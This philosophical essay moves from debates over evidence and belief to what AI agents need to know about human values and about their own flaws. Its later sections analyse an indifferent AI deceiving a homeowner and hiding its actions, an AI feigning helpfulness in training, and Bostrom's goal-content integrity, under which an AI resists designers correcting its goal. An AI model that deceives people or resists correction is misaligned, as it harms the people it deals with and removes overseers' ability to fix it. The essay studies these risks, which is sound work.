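Brössel and colleagues defend Adam Leite's 2007 reply to Kelly, which distinguishes the evidence for a claim from a person's reason to believe it. A fossil shell on a mountain supports the claim that the rock was once under water, whether or not anybody cares. An instrumentalist can accept this and still hold that the shell gives a person a reason to believe the claim only if they have a suitable goal. The distinction explains why evidence seems independent of our wishes. It accounts less well for Kelly's intuition that somebody who sees the evidence and believes the opposite has made a mistake, whatever their goals.

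Mark Schroeder suggests that no truth is useless. In his example, Mary wants new shoes, and a mistake about how many moons Jupiter has might lead her to make other mistakes, one of which might eventually make the shoes harder to get. This requires all of a person's beliefs to be connected closely enough for an error to spread that far. Many connections are much too weak for this, as with Yudkowsky's penny and the Moon. A weak connection gives Mary only a weak reason to believe the truth about Jupiter's moons, whereas Kelly's reason to believe that Russell was left-handed was supposed to be strong.

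Believing what the evidence supports is generally useful, and Kelly's side holds that we also have reasons to do so that don't depend on its usefulness. *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity* (Cowie, 2014) argues that only instrumentalists can avoid treating the match between these reasons and usefulness as an embarrassing coincidence. But the two may have a common explanation. Evidence indicates what is true, and actions based on true beliefs tend to succeed, so beliefs that follow the evidence will usually be useful even if usefulness is not what makes them rational. The match is also imperfect, since in Kelly's examples following the evidence has no apparent use.

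Other instrumentalists appeal to goals beyond those a person actually has. According to *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference* (Müller and Díaz, 2025), Cowie and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen both appeal to the goals a person ought to have. Steglich-Petersen's example is a gardener whose lawn repair kit may be harming the environment. The gardener ought to want to know whether it is, and so has a reason to believe what the evidence shows. When there is no reason to care about a question, evidence permits a belief but does not require it. Michelle Dyke appeals instead to the goals of groups, which can give members reasons that their own goals do not.

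These goals need a source. A gardener who doesn't care about the environment has the reason Steglich-Petersen describes only if some other standard, such as morality, requires them to care. On Dyke's account, likewise, an agent has reasons only as a member of a group. Neither account supports the convergence argument, which is meant to apply to almost any final goal an agent might actually have.

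Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, accepts that these reasons do not apply to everyone. He presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: everyone has a reason to believe in accord with the evidence, that reason is instrumental, and no instrumental reason applies to everyone. Most instrumentalists try to reject the last claim. Some say that all agents want the truth about everything, which is hard to believe given Kelly's report about himself. Others follow Kornblith in saying that true beliefs serve any goals at all, but Sharadin notes that Robert Nozick, an early proponent of this idea, claimed only that they serve almost all purposes, which does not guarantee a reason for every agent in every case.

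Sharadin therefore rejects the first claim and tries to explain why it seems true. Following the evidence is useful so often that we might easily come to think everyone always has reason to do it. McGrath raises a difficulty for any account that relies on the general benefits of a habit. He has a reason to wear a seatbelt when he moves his car from the driveway to the quiet street outside, because it is good to wear one whenever the car is moving. But this reason is weak enough that a little discomfort could outweigh it. If he thinks his cat is outside and then sees it asleep on the bookshelf, however, he has a very strong reason to change his mind, and that reason seems to come from seeing the cat, not from the benefits of good habits.

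Müller and Díaz tested whether non-philosophers share Kelly's intuition. In one of their stories, Nancy has no desire to know Delaware's official drink, but a friend she knows to be very reliable tells her that it is milk. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that she ought to believe it. The average rating across this and two similar stories was about 5.5 in the first study and 5.6 in the second, so participants tended to share Kelly's intuition.

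However, many participants did not accept the stories as Kelly would have intended. In the first study, 109 of 189 people rejected at least one condition, and 69 of them thought the character did prefer true beliefs to false ones on the matter. In the second, 174 of 301 rejected at least one. Some of the apparent support for the objection may therefore come from people who assumed the character had a goal that the story didn't give her, although the average ratings excluded most of those who rejected a condition. When Müller and Díaz compared the possible explanations together, only one predicted whether participants thought the character ought to believe the claim. It was that she should prefer to believe what the available information supports, even if she has no such preference, which is closest to Cowie's and Steglich-Petersen's replies.

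Nancy's friend has already told her about the milk, and Kelly has already come across the evidence about Russell, so neither example shows that people ought to look for evidence. It would be much harder to believe that Nancy did something wrong by never looking up Delaware's official drink. Kelly can therefore be right about how people should respond to evidence even if they have no reason to gather it.

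### Belief as an attitude that aims at truth

A rival tradition starts from the nature of belief instead of the believer's goals. In *Deciding to Believe*, Bernard Williams argued that beliefs aim at truth, and that this is why we cannot choose them. If I could believe at will that I was rich, I would know that I could do so whether or not I was rich. So I could not regard the result as a belief, which is supposed to represent how things are.

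David Velleman used the idea that beliefs aim at truth to distinguish belief from other states of mind. A person who imagines that the house is on fire, or assumes it for the sake of argument, treats the claim as true in some sense. In *On the Aim of Belief* (2000), Velleman says that a state counts as a belief because the person, or some part of their mind working without their attention, regulates it so as to accept the claim only if it is true. Imagination isn't regulated this way, so a person can go on imagining a fire when they can see that there isn't one.

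Nishi Shah pointed out a difficulty with this in *How Truth Governs Belief* (2003). Wishful thinking can produce real beliefs, so the regulation must be weak enough to allow it. But when people consciously ask whether to believe something, they find that only its truth matters. A man deciding whether to believe his wife is faithful has to consider whether she is, and cannot settle the matter by considering how much happier the belief would make him. A weak tendency towards truth does not explain why he cannot. Shah argues that the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness, so anyone who asks what to believe is already applying it.

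Ralph Wedgwood also treats the aim of belief as a standard, holding in *The Aim of Belief* (2002) that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) denies that this gives us any special obligation. In his view, genuine advice about what to believe always comes from more general values, such as moral or personal ones. Calling a false belief incorrect may then only describe it, much as calling a chess move illegal describes the move without telling anyone to play chess.

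These versions of the idea have different implications for an agent's errors. If Velleman is right, anything that has beliefs has at least some tendency to correct false ones, even when they are useless. Shah's version implies this mainly for questions the agent deliberates about. A belief can be incorrect by Wedgwood's standard even if nothing leads the agent to correct it. In every version, an agent can aim at the truth and still have false beliefs. For example, the dam builder that was certain the rock was unsound was not thinking wishfully, but it had no reason of its own to pay for a survey.

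An agent may also not need beliefs in this sense. Even if beliefs aim at truth by definition, a creature could guide its actions with states that function mostly like beliefs but are regulated for something else, such as usefulness. Refusing to call those states beliefs would not make the creature more accurate. Sharadin has a similar worry about the claim that all agents must want the truth because wanting it is part of what makes them agents. He follows David Enoch, who argued that something can lack the features in a philosopher's definition of an agent and still function perfectly well.

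### Which questions to ask and how finely to answer them

Even if every belief aims at truth, it does not follow that an agent should believe every truth. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi showed in *Does Thought Imply Ought?* (2007) that nobody could obey a rule to believe whatever is true. Their example is the claim that it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining. This is sometimes true, but it becomes false as soon as somebody believes it. A weaker rule is to believe something only if it is true, and an agent with no beliefs would obey that rule.

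William James noticed in 1896 that seeking truth and avoiding error are different goals, and that a person has to decide how to weigh them. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each true belief and loses 4 for each false one. If it gives a claim a probability of *p*, believing the claim earns it *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that fewer than 1,000 people live downstream of a dam, and 30 per cent sure that the number is between 300 and 350, believing the rough answer earns it an average of 0.75 points, while believing the precise one loses it an average of 2.5.

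An agent that aims only at truth will therefore settle for the rough answer. It would accept the precise one on the same evidence only if being right about it were worth more than 9.3 points. Someone planning an evacuation might well value precision that highly, but because of the plan, not the nature of belief. If 320 people live there, the belief that fewer than 1,000 do is completely true, so a coarse model can be as true as a detailed one.

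A worse flaw in the points system is that an agent can gain points without end by adding trivial beliefs. If it is certain that it is raining, it can also believe that it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese, and it can replace the second half with any other claim to gain another point. It could also join 20 unrelated beliefs with "and" to form more than a million combinations. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman proposed that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities, and should add a new belief only if they have good grounds for it and are interested in whether it is true.

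Harman's principle concerns beliefs a person explicitly holds in mind or memory. You don't need to store the fact that 4,812 is greater than 7, because you can work it out instantly if asked. The principle is most compelling for minds with little memory, but even with more storage, it would take effort to form each trivial belief and to search through the collection later.

Jane Friedman drew a more radical conclusion in *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology* (2018). Junk beliefs are beliefs about matters that don't interest the person who holds them. She argued that if we should avoid them even when the evidence is conclusive, then evidence alone never requires anyone to form a belief, and a complete account of what to believe has to refer to people's interests. This conflicts with Kelly's view if he means that evidence about Russell is enough to require a belief, but it is compatible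 with the weaker claim that anyone who takes up the question should follow the evidence.

Stephen Grimm argues that even trivial beliefs are open to judgement. Berker's handout describes Grimm's example of somebody who idly scans a desk for dust, counts carelessly and concludes that there are 18 specks. The belief seems unjustified although nothing depends on it. Grimm's explanation is that other people might someday need the information, so we should take care of it on their behalf. Berker objects that, by the same reasoning, it would be wrong to crumple a piece of paper because somebody else might need a smooth one. A simpler explanation is that the careless counter answered a question badly, and we can criticise the answer without thinking that anyone ought to have asked the question.

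Philosophers increasingly study inquiry separately from belief. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), Friedman imagines wanting to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has and spending an hour in the street counting them. Her evidence also supports many conclusions about the people, cars and conversations around her, but if she stops to draw them all, she will lose count. A good inquirer therefore has to ignore many truths she could easily learn. Which ones she can ignore depends on the question she has chosen, but she should still answer that question according to the evidence.

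Norms for belief therefore do little to remove blind spots that consist of ignorance or coarse distinctions. They apply more directly to false beliefs, and they may also make an agent more accurate about things it learns by accident. A person who walks past a sign cannot easily avoid reading it, and will usually believe it. An agent whose senses work the same way will pick up many useless truths, but one that can choose what to look at, or discard observations before interpreting them, will pick up fewer without having to believe anything false.

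### False beliefs that evolution might favour

Natural selection has shaped animals' minds, but it doesn't favor true beliefs for their own sake. In later work that McGrath quotes, Kornblith says that an animal's ways of learning about the world must be reliable enough for its species to survive. He repeats Quine's remark that creatures without such reliability tend to die before they reproduce. McGrath asks whether the standard might differ by subject, and be higher for perception than for moral or religious beliefs. Accuracy would then be selective, depending on what an animal needs to survive, much as an AI's accuracy might depend on what it needs to reach its goal.

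Stich argued in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) that selection can favour less reliable thinking. Accurate methods may take more time and energy, and some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose one rustle in the grass in 20 is a snake, and an animal loses 1 unit of fitness by fleeing and 100 by being bitten. An animal that ignores every rustle loses an average of 5 units per rustle, while one that always flees loses 1. If the second animal flees because it believes that every rustle is a snake, it is wrong 95 per cent of the time but still does better than the first.

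But the animal does not need the false belief. It would behave the same way if it correctly gave a snake a 5 per cent chance and fled whenever the chance was above 1 per cent. Cautious behaviour is therefore not evidence of a mistaken belief. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett made this kind of distinction in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), where they asked which false beliefs selection might have favoured because they were false and helpful. The false belief can lead to a worse choice in another decision. Suppose the animal cannot flee and can protect itself only by giving up a meal worth 20. Its expected loss from the risk is 5, so it should keep eating, but an animal that is certain there is a snake will give up the meal.

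McKay and Dennett set aside false beliefs that result from a breakdown, as in some delusions, and those that are side effects of limited but generally useful minds. They thought the best remaining candidates for useful false beliefs were positive illusions, the tendency of many people to overrate their own qualities, their control over events and their prospects. Some evidence suggests that these illusions help people persevere and stay healthy. If so, some errors persist because they are useful, and a creature that corrected them would do worse. Other researchers dispute how common or beneficial positive illusions are.

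Evolved animals are a poor comparison for an agent that deliberately improves its own mind. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so it can favour a false belief that frustrates the animal's own goals. A self-improver would have good reason to remove such a belief. Selection also has to work with the minds that already exist. If people need confidence to persevere, and their confidence depends on what they believe about their chances, then overestimating their chances may be the only available way to keep them going. An agent that could change its motivation directly could persevere while correctly believing that it would probably fail.

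A self-improver would also have trouble deliberately giving itself a useful false belief. Like the person in Williams's argument, it would know that it had chosen the belief without regard to its truth. It might avoid this problem by erasing its memory of the choice, but it would then be unable to set the false belief aside when a new decision depended on the truth. Evolution does not have this problem because it can produce animals with false beliefs without having any beliefs itself. A deliberate self-improver therefore has less reason than an evolved animal to hold false beliefs, though this does not make it less willing to remain ignorant.

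Evolution can act against some false beliefs that a self-improver would miss, because selection depends on what beliefs lead to, regardless of what the animal thinks of them. If a population of animals is certain that a poisonous berry is safe, the ones that avoid it for any reason will still leave more descendants. A self-improver uses its existing beliefs to decide what to revise, so if it is equally certain that the berry is safe, it will see no reason to revise that belief.

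## What an agent needs to know about human values

An AI can understand people in at least three ways. Suppose an AI wants to buy a house on the site of its planned reservoir, and the owner, Marta, has lived there all her life. The AI may know what she will do, for instance that she will refuse $200,000 and accept $300,000. It may know what she cares about, which is the orchard her parents planted. It may also know what would be good for her, which might be to leave, because her well contains arsenic and she doesn't know it.

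An AI can have one of these pieces of knowledge without the others. It might predict Marta's answer from sales records without knowing anything about the orchard. It might know all about the orchard and still misjudge her price, and it could know both without knowing about the arsenic. What would be good for her is the hardest of the three to establish, because philosophers disagree about whether it depends on what she wants now, what she would want if she knew more, or something independent of her wishes.

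### Goals that leave people out

If the dam builder's goal doesn't involve people, they matter to it only insofar as they affect the dam. Suppose the shortest access road crosses the village graveyard. A detour would lower the agent's utility by 3, and a blockade by villagers would lower it by 20. The agent should take the detour if it thinks the chance of a blockade is above 15 per cent, so it would choose the same route whether its estimate was 20 per cent or 95 per cent. It has to know that people tend to defend graveyards, but it doesn't need to know anything about grief or religion.

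The general argument for a coarse model of people goes as follows.

1. People affect this agent's goal only through their actions.
2. Only some of those actions make much difference to it, such as suing, blocking a road or cutting off the power.
3. The agent needs to predict these actions only accurately enough to choose between its own options.
4. Records of how people have behaved before are usually accurate enough for that.

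The fourth step can fail when the agent thinks of a new option. Suppose it could add a footbridge to the direct road for 1, so that families could still visit the graves. If the villagers object to losing access, the bridge will prevent a blockade. If they object to lorries driving over the dead, they will certainly block the road anyway. If the two objections are equally likely, the direct road with a bridge costs 11 on average, so the agent still takes the detour for 3. If it could first find out which objection the villagers have, its cost would be 1 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 2. Learning what the villagers care about is therefore worth 1 to the agent, even if it doesn't care about them.

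That value disappears if the agent becomes powerful enough. If it could clear any blockade for less than 1, it would take the direct road without a bridge, whatever the villagers cared about. A more powerful agent with this sort of goal can therefore have less reason to understand people than a weaker one.

### Goals that need people's cooperation

An agent that needs people to work for it or sell to it must know what they will agree to. Agreeing is a behaviour, so the same argument applies, and the agent's task is easier when many people are involved. If it employs 1,000 people who each have a 90 per cent chance of turning up, it can expect about 900 and will almost never get fewer than 870, even if it doesn't know who will stay at home or why.

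This calculation assumes that people decide independently. In a strike, all 1,000 may stay away at once because they share a grievance, and an agent that knows only the usual attendance will not predict this.

A coarse model also works badly in long negotiations. Marta might want $300,000 to leave in June but accept $250,000 if she can stay until her orchard's October harvest. If the delay costs the agent $10,000, knowing about the orchard saves it $40,000. The agent might find the same deal by trial and error, but ten terms with two options each make 1,024 packages, and Marta will lose patience long before the agent has tried them all.

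An AI making an unusual request has no records of similar requests to learn from. If it asks a village to move its dead, it has to predict the villagers' answer from the reasons people agree to things. Richens and Everitt's theorem also suggests that the AI needs to know what people care about, since an agent that copes with changed conditions must know the causes of whatever affects its goal, and what people care about is one cause of what they do.

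If the agent will depend on the same people for 30 years, it also has a reason to learn what is good for them. Arsenic in the wells would eventually reduce how much work they could do, even if none of them knew about it. But this gives the agent a reason to learn only about harms that affect the work. A solvent that made workers ill at 40 would matter to it, while one that made them ill after they retired would matter only if it deterred new recruits. If robots later replaced the workers, the agent could discard what it knew about human health.

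### A goal meant to serve people

Designers may try to give an AI a goal that serves people and get it slightly wrong. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever its user specifies. A user whose mother is in a burning building asks for her to be further from its centre, and the pump throws her out of the building. The pump also has a button for users who regret a wish, and it makes outcomes in which anyone presses the button extremely unlikely. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. The pump does what its settings require without needing any information about what the user wanted.

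An agent may have no reason to find out what its designers want. Suppose they want it to improve people's wellbeing but give it the goal of maximising how satisfied people say they are. A drug would produce reported satisfaction of 9 and wellbeing of 2, while better housing would produce reported satisfaction of 7 and wellbeing of 8. The agent will choose the drug. Learning that its designers meant wellbeing would not change this choice, so the information would not help it achieve its goal.

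The answer is different if the agent's goal is to maximise whichever of the two its designers meant. If it thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that they meant wellbeing, the drug and the housing both have an expected score of 7.25, and finding out which they meant would raise the expected score by 1.5. An agent therefore has a reason to learn its designers' intentions if its goal refers to them.

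### Loosemore and the dopamine drip

Some people find it absurd that a superintelligence could misunderstand its purpose so badly. In 2012, the writer Gary Marcus imagined a computer, programmed to maximise human pleasure, that puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, argues that such a machine would contradict itself. It would know that its reasoning was fallible, that programmers make mistakes, and that its own programmers thought the drip plan resulted from one, yet it would act as if its conclusion were infallible. Loosemore adds that a machine with this habit would have ignored inconvenient evidence many times before, so it would probably never have become superintelligent.

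One critic replied by calling the definition of "benevolence" in the AI's code B001 and what people mean by the word B002. An AI programmed to maximise B001 might realise that its designers would have preferred B002, but the critic asked why that would make it switch. Loosemore answered that this merely repeated the standard argument his essay was meant to refute.

The critic is right about an agent whose goal really is B001. If the AI wrongly predicts that the drip will increase B001, it has made a factual mistake, and knowing that it is fallible gives it a reason to check. But if the drip will increase B001, the AI has made no mistake by its own standard. The programmers' protests show that the programmers wanted something else, but are not evidence that the drip will produce less B001.

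Loosemore is more persuasive about how to design an AI. Programmers could include checking code that makes the AI consult them whenever its plans might conflict with their intentions. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why the code would not make the AI consult them first. This is a good answer as long as the code covers every plan and the AI describes its plans honestly. But the code only requires the AI to find out what the programmers say, and they might approve a plan they would have hated if they had understood it.

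He also thinks the frightening scenarios depend on an old-fashioned design, an AI that reasons by strict logic from explicit goals. He prefers systems in which a great many weak constraints influence each decision, as he believes they do in people. Such a system could treat the programmers' protest as one more constraint. Whether it gave up the drip would still depend on how much weight the protest had against everything else, and its designers could get that weight wrong too.

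Rob Bensinger of MIRI had already answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in the essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In a passage quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Bensinger argues that programmers must choose the first AI's goal before anybody fully understands human values. Their imperfect understanding will keep influencing what the AI does "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". They can't solve this by telling the AI to adopt better values once it understands them, because they would have to define "better" in the code.

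Bensinger's title, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", attributes more knowledge to an advanced AI than the convergence argument can guarantee. An AI that had no reason to study people, and whose training hadn't already taught it about them, could learn what they value but wouldn't know it.

### Petersen on goals that an AI must work out

An agent that is unsure what its designers meant has a reason to learn about them. Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that nearly every superintelligence with a complicated goal would be in a similar position. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper into clips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI must work out some of the answers itself.

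To improve its final goal, an AI needs some standard to judge the goal by, but then that standard seems to be its real final goal. Petersen traces this problem to David Hume and suggests that the AI can look for the version of its goal that is most coherent with everything else it wants and believes. A person who wants to be happy does something similar in deciding what happiness would consist of.

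Coherence also requires an agent to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street about a woman, Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will care about the pain when the day comes, so she may have to work against her future self by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

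Petersen thinks there is no sharp line, for software that can copy and rewrite itself, between a future self and a descendant that carries on the same project. He applies the same reasoning to the AI's relationship with its designers. The AI carries on their project, so it should settle the details of its goal by asking why they wanted paperclips, and it will conclude that the clips should be useful. The designers' projects are connected with other people's in the same way, so the AI ends up looking for the best fit between everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

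If this is right, an AI with a vague goal must learn what people care about to know what it wants itself. That would be a much stronger reason to learn about human values than the convergence argument provides. But the weakest step is looking backwards to the AI's designers. An agent wants its future selves to keep its goal because this makes the goal more likely to be achieved, and it has no similar reason to adopt its designers' purposes. Coherence doesn't provide one either, since a goal that counts every paperclip, however tiny, is as consistent as one that counts only useful paperclips. Petersen himself mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering.

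Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, partly because his argument needs all six claims listed in his conclusion to be true. If the claims were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent to produce that figure. He also makes an exception for goals so simple that the AI has nothing to work out, such as making as many objects as possible with an exact alloy, shape and size.

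### Barnett and the replies

Bensinger assumed that programmers would write the goal before the AI understood people. With language models the order is usually reversed, because they learn a great deal about people in pretraining. Barnett asked whether this should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic.

He distinguished between understanding human values, being able to specify them, and caring about them. He claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made them much easier to specify, because anybody could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. People could therefore use its answers as a rough "human value function", whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. He agreed that MIRI had never expected an AI to have trouble understanding human values, and he did not argue that GPT-4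 cared about them.

Barnett also gave evidence that MIRI had expected this to be difficult. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* as a fairly realistic fictional depiction of AI. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room.

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's post that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said he had emphasised the complexity of human values because designers would have to get all of it into the AI's preferences. In his view, getting it into the AI's predictions helps only the way smoother ball bearings would help somebody build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky was answering a claim that Barnett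 had explicitly disclaimed.

Another commenter suggested that, on Barnett's view, designers no longer had to write out human values, because a short program could ask GPT what was good. A critic replied that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody regards this as progress on alignment. A defender of Barnett's view answered that the stranger would be slow and would know nothing about the decision, while a language model built into the AI could follow all of the AI's reasoning.

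Another commenter observed that a better world model makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. An AI that wants to help people could behave identically in training to one that wants something else and acts helpfully so that it can pursue its own aim later. The outcome then depends on which goal training is more likely to produce, and making both easier to specify need not change that. In the same discussion, Vojta Kovarik accepted that current language models care about people's preferences, but said the problem had always been to make powerful AIs care robustly.

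Barnett's evidence seriously weakens the argument that designers would have to write out human values by hand, but it does much less to weaken the argument that an AI might learn those values and pursue something else. The two sides also had different standards for a good specification of human values. Barnett used the judgement of an ordinary person, while Yudkowsky had once proposed a more ambitious target, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. That target is closer to what would be good for people, since an AI that agrees with ordinary people will share their mistakes about what is good for them. Barnett regards the proposal as an ideal to hope for, but not as necessary for avoiding human extinction.

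Neither side in this debate relied on the convergence argument. GPT-4 learned about human values in pretraining, and Yudkowsky was describing what a superintelligence would find easy to predict, which is little evidence of whether it would have any reason to predict it.

### How well models predict moral judgements

Barnett expected AIs to soon be able to tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) found that they already could for everyday manners in the United States. They combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had 555 Americans each rate the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, then asked models to predict the average ratings.

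OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the 555 people did. Of three later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of the participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they were trying to predict the average while the people were giving their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues argue that such an opinion is largely an estimate of what the culture accepts, which is plausible for manners but would be less so for abortion.

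Even GPT-4.5, the best model, made some strange mistakes. It predicted an acceptability rating of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, while people gave it 7.72, and it rated reading in church much less acceptable than people did. Different models' errors were also correlated, so a second model would not reliably catch the first one's mistakes.

Models match people's moral attitudes less closely outside the West. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models with two international surveys of moral attitudes, one covering 19 topics in 55 countries and the other eight topics in 39 countries. On the larger survey, the best models' scores had a correlation of about 0.90 with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. Squaring these figures gives a rough estimate of how much of the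 variation in people's answers the models captured, about 67 per cent in the West and 37 per cent elsewhere.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) describes two earlier studies, each with tens of thousands of participants from dozens of countries, in which GPT models' answers to questions about values were closer to those of people in Western countries or countries culturally similar to the United States. This doesn't prove that the models are ignorant of other countries' values, since a model, like a person, may answer as an American and still know what most Indonesians think. More direct evidence comes from *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), whose title states its main finding. It also cites earlier work in which telling a model which country to represent did not guarantee accurate answers.

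Models also represent disagreement within a population poorly. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models matched human judgements when people largely agreed, but failed to reflect the range of opinion when people were divided, and they drew on a narrower set of values. Prompting them to consider more values greatly reduced this gap, which suggests that they had learned some of the missing values but weren't using them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. Larger models' answers matched people's overall preferences, such as saving more lives, but followed them almost without exception, while people's answers were more mixed.

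Whether a coarse model of human values hinders an AI depends on its goal. Suppose six in ten patients want the strongest painkiller and four would rather stay alert, but a hospital AI believes they all want the painkiller. If its goal is to give each patient what they want, this error makes it fail four in ten of them. If its goal is only to win the approval of most patients, the error doesn't hinder it, and it has no reason to start asking patients what they prefer.

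These studies mostly measure how well models know what people approve of. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates approval from behavior by asking models three questions about reporting a wrongdoer: what would be right, what people would do, and what the model itself would do. The models' answers followed known human tendencies, such as reporting serious crimes more often and close friends less often. But the study collected no human answers to the same scenarios, so it cannot show how accurately the models predicted what people would do. Testing whether a model knows what would be good for people would be even harder, because a survey can't settle the correct answer.

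### Not caring and not knowing

An AI that understands people without caring about them can choose harms that help it reach its goal. If it wanted to flood a valley where Marta owns an orchard, it might promise her that it will save the orchard, or frighten her about arsenic so that she sells cheaply, and it would know which of its actions to hide. An AI that never needed to understand her might flood the valley because its model includes the houses but not the people living in them. The harm would then be a side effect that fell on whoever was in the way. People could still drown, but they would be more likely to see the danger coming because the AI would not know it had anything to conceal.

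More information about people's values helps an AI that cares about people but misunderstands what they want. If somebody tells the hospital AI that four patients in ten want to stay alert, it will start asking patients what they prefer. Telling the reservoir AI that people live in the houses won't change what it does unless their deaths affect its goal, for instance through a large fine. An AI that already manipulates people can use better information about what they care about to manipulate them more effectively.

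The two AIs would also respond differently if their developers managed to change their goals to serving people. The manipulator could serve people well immediately, because it already understands them. The reservoir AI would at first be clumsy and perhaps dangerous, although it would now have a reason to learn. Teaching an AI about human values is therefore risky, because it makes a well-meaning AI more helpful but an indifferent one better at getting its way.

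Developers cannot use a test of moral knowledge to determine which of these AIs they have. The reservoir AI might fail a test like the one Strimling and colleagues used, but the manipulator could get nearly full marks. To detect it, testers would have to find out what it does when deceiving somebody would serve its goal and it believes nobody will notice. A well-meaning AI could also do badly on the test, for example if it had the regional gap that Mohammadi and colleagues measured, and better information about those regions might be enough to correct it.

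## What an agent needs to know about its own flaws

Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to study itself carefully before rewriting its own code, partly to avoid changing its goals by accident. He also expected it to work out exactly what its goals are, because its designers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm and later versions would try to make their own edits.

Suppose an AI that makes paperclips could edit itself in a way that would raise its output by 10 per cent but has a 2 per cent chance of replacing its goal with one that produces no paperclips. If it makes the edit without checking, its expected output is 1.078 times its present output. Reliably checking beforehand whether the goal would survive raises this to 1.098, because the AI would reject the edit whenever it would replace the goal. The check is therefore worth 2 per cent of present output for as long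 as the AI runs, which could justify a very thorough one. But it only needs to find flaws that would reduce the number of paperclips.

### Four kinds of flaw

How much an agent would gain by finding a flaw depends on how much the flaw hinders its goal. Suppose the delivery robot now makes 10,000 deliveries a year and aims to make as many prompt deliveries as it can. It has four flaws.

1. It underestimates how long parking takes on busy streets. It arrives two minutes later than it predicted, and it could save those minutes by parking elsewhere. This is a frequent error.
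2. Its map shows a certain underpass as always open. Twice a year the underpass floods and the robot loses an hour. This is a rare error.
3. It obeys any diversion sign that looks official. Nobody has ever put up a false one, but a competitor who did so could cost it 30 minutes on every delivery. This is an exploitable error.
4. It counts a parcel as delivered once the parcel is on the doorstep, whereas its designers wanted somebody to receive it. Thieves take 200 parcels a year. This is a goal fault.

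The frequent error causes 20,000 minutes of delay a year, so the robot has a strong reason to find it, and it is also easy to find. If arrival times vary around the robot's predictions with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the average arrival time over 400 deliveries should normally fall within about a minute of the average prediction. A consistent two-minute delay would stand out after about two weeks.

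The agent loses only 120 minutes a year to the rare error, which would not justify much investigation. It is also easy to attribute two bad days among 10,000 deliveries to chance. The theorem on many goals also allows large errors about rare events.

The exploitable error wastes no time until somebody exploits it, but then it can waste up to 300,000 minutes a year. If the robot puts the chance of that at 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is 3,000 minutes, but at 0.01 per cent it is only 30. The robot's records are little help in choosing between these figures. They are a fair guide to how often an underpass will flood, because flooding doesn't depend on the robot's mistakes. But a competitor might look for those mistakes, and one who found this error could trigger it every day.

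The fault in the robot's goal is a fault only by the designers' standard. It does not hinder the robot in achieving that goal, because stolen parcels still count as prompt deliveries. Under the convergence argument, the robot therefore has no reason to look for the fault, or to correct it if somebody points it out.

### Why an agent might protect a fault in its goal

Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, which he calls goal-content integrity, because it is more likely to achieve those goals if it still has them later. Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver parcels promptly, and its designers want to correct this by giving it the goal of handing each parcel to a person. The robot would then wait at doors and make fewer prompt deliveries, so judged by its present goal, the correction would introduce a frequent new error.

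Bostrom and Omohundro both allow exceptions. An agent may gain by adopting a goal that others can see, such as keeping its promises or, in one of Omohundro's examples, taking revenge on anyone who harms it even when revenge leaves it worse off. It may also change a goal because others want it to. If customers stopped using the robot because of the thefts, it might adopt the goal of handing parcels over so that it would have more deliveries to make. But it would be responding to the loss of customers, not to its designers' mistake, and it would have no such reason to repair a fault that customers never noticed.

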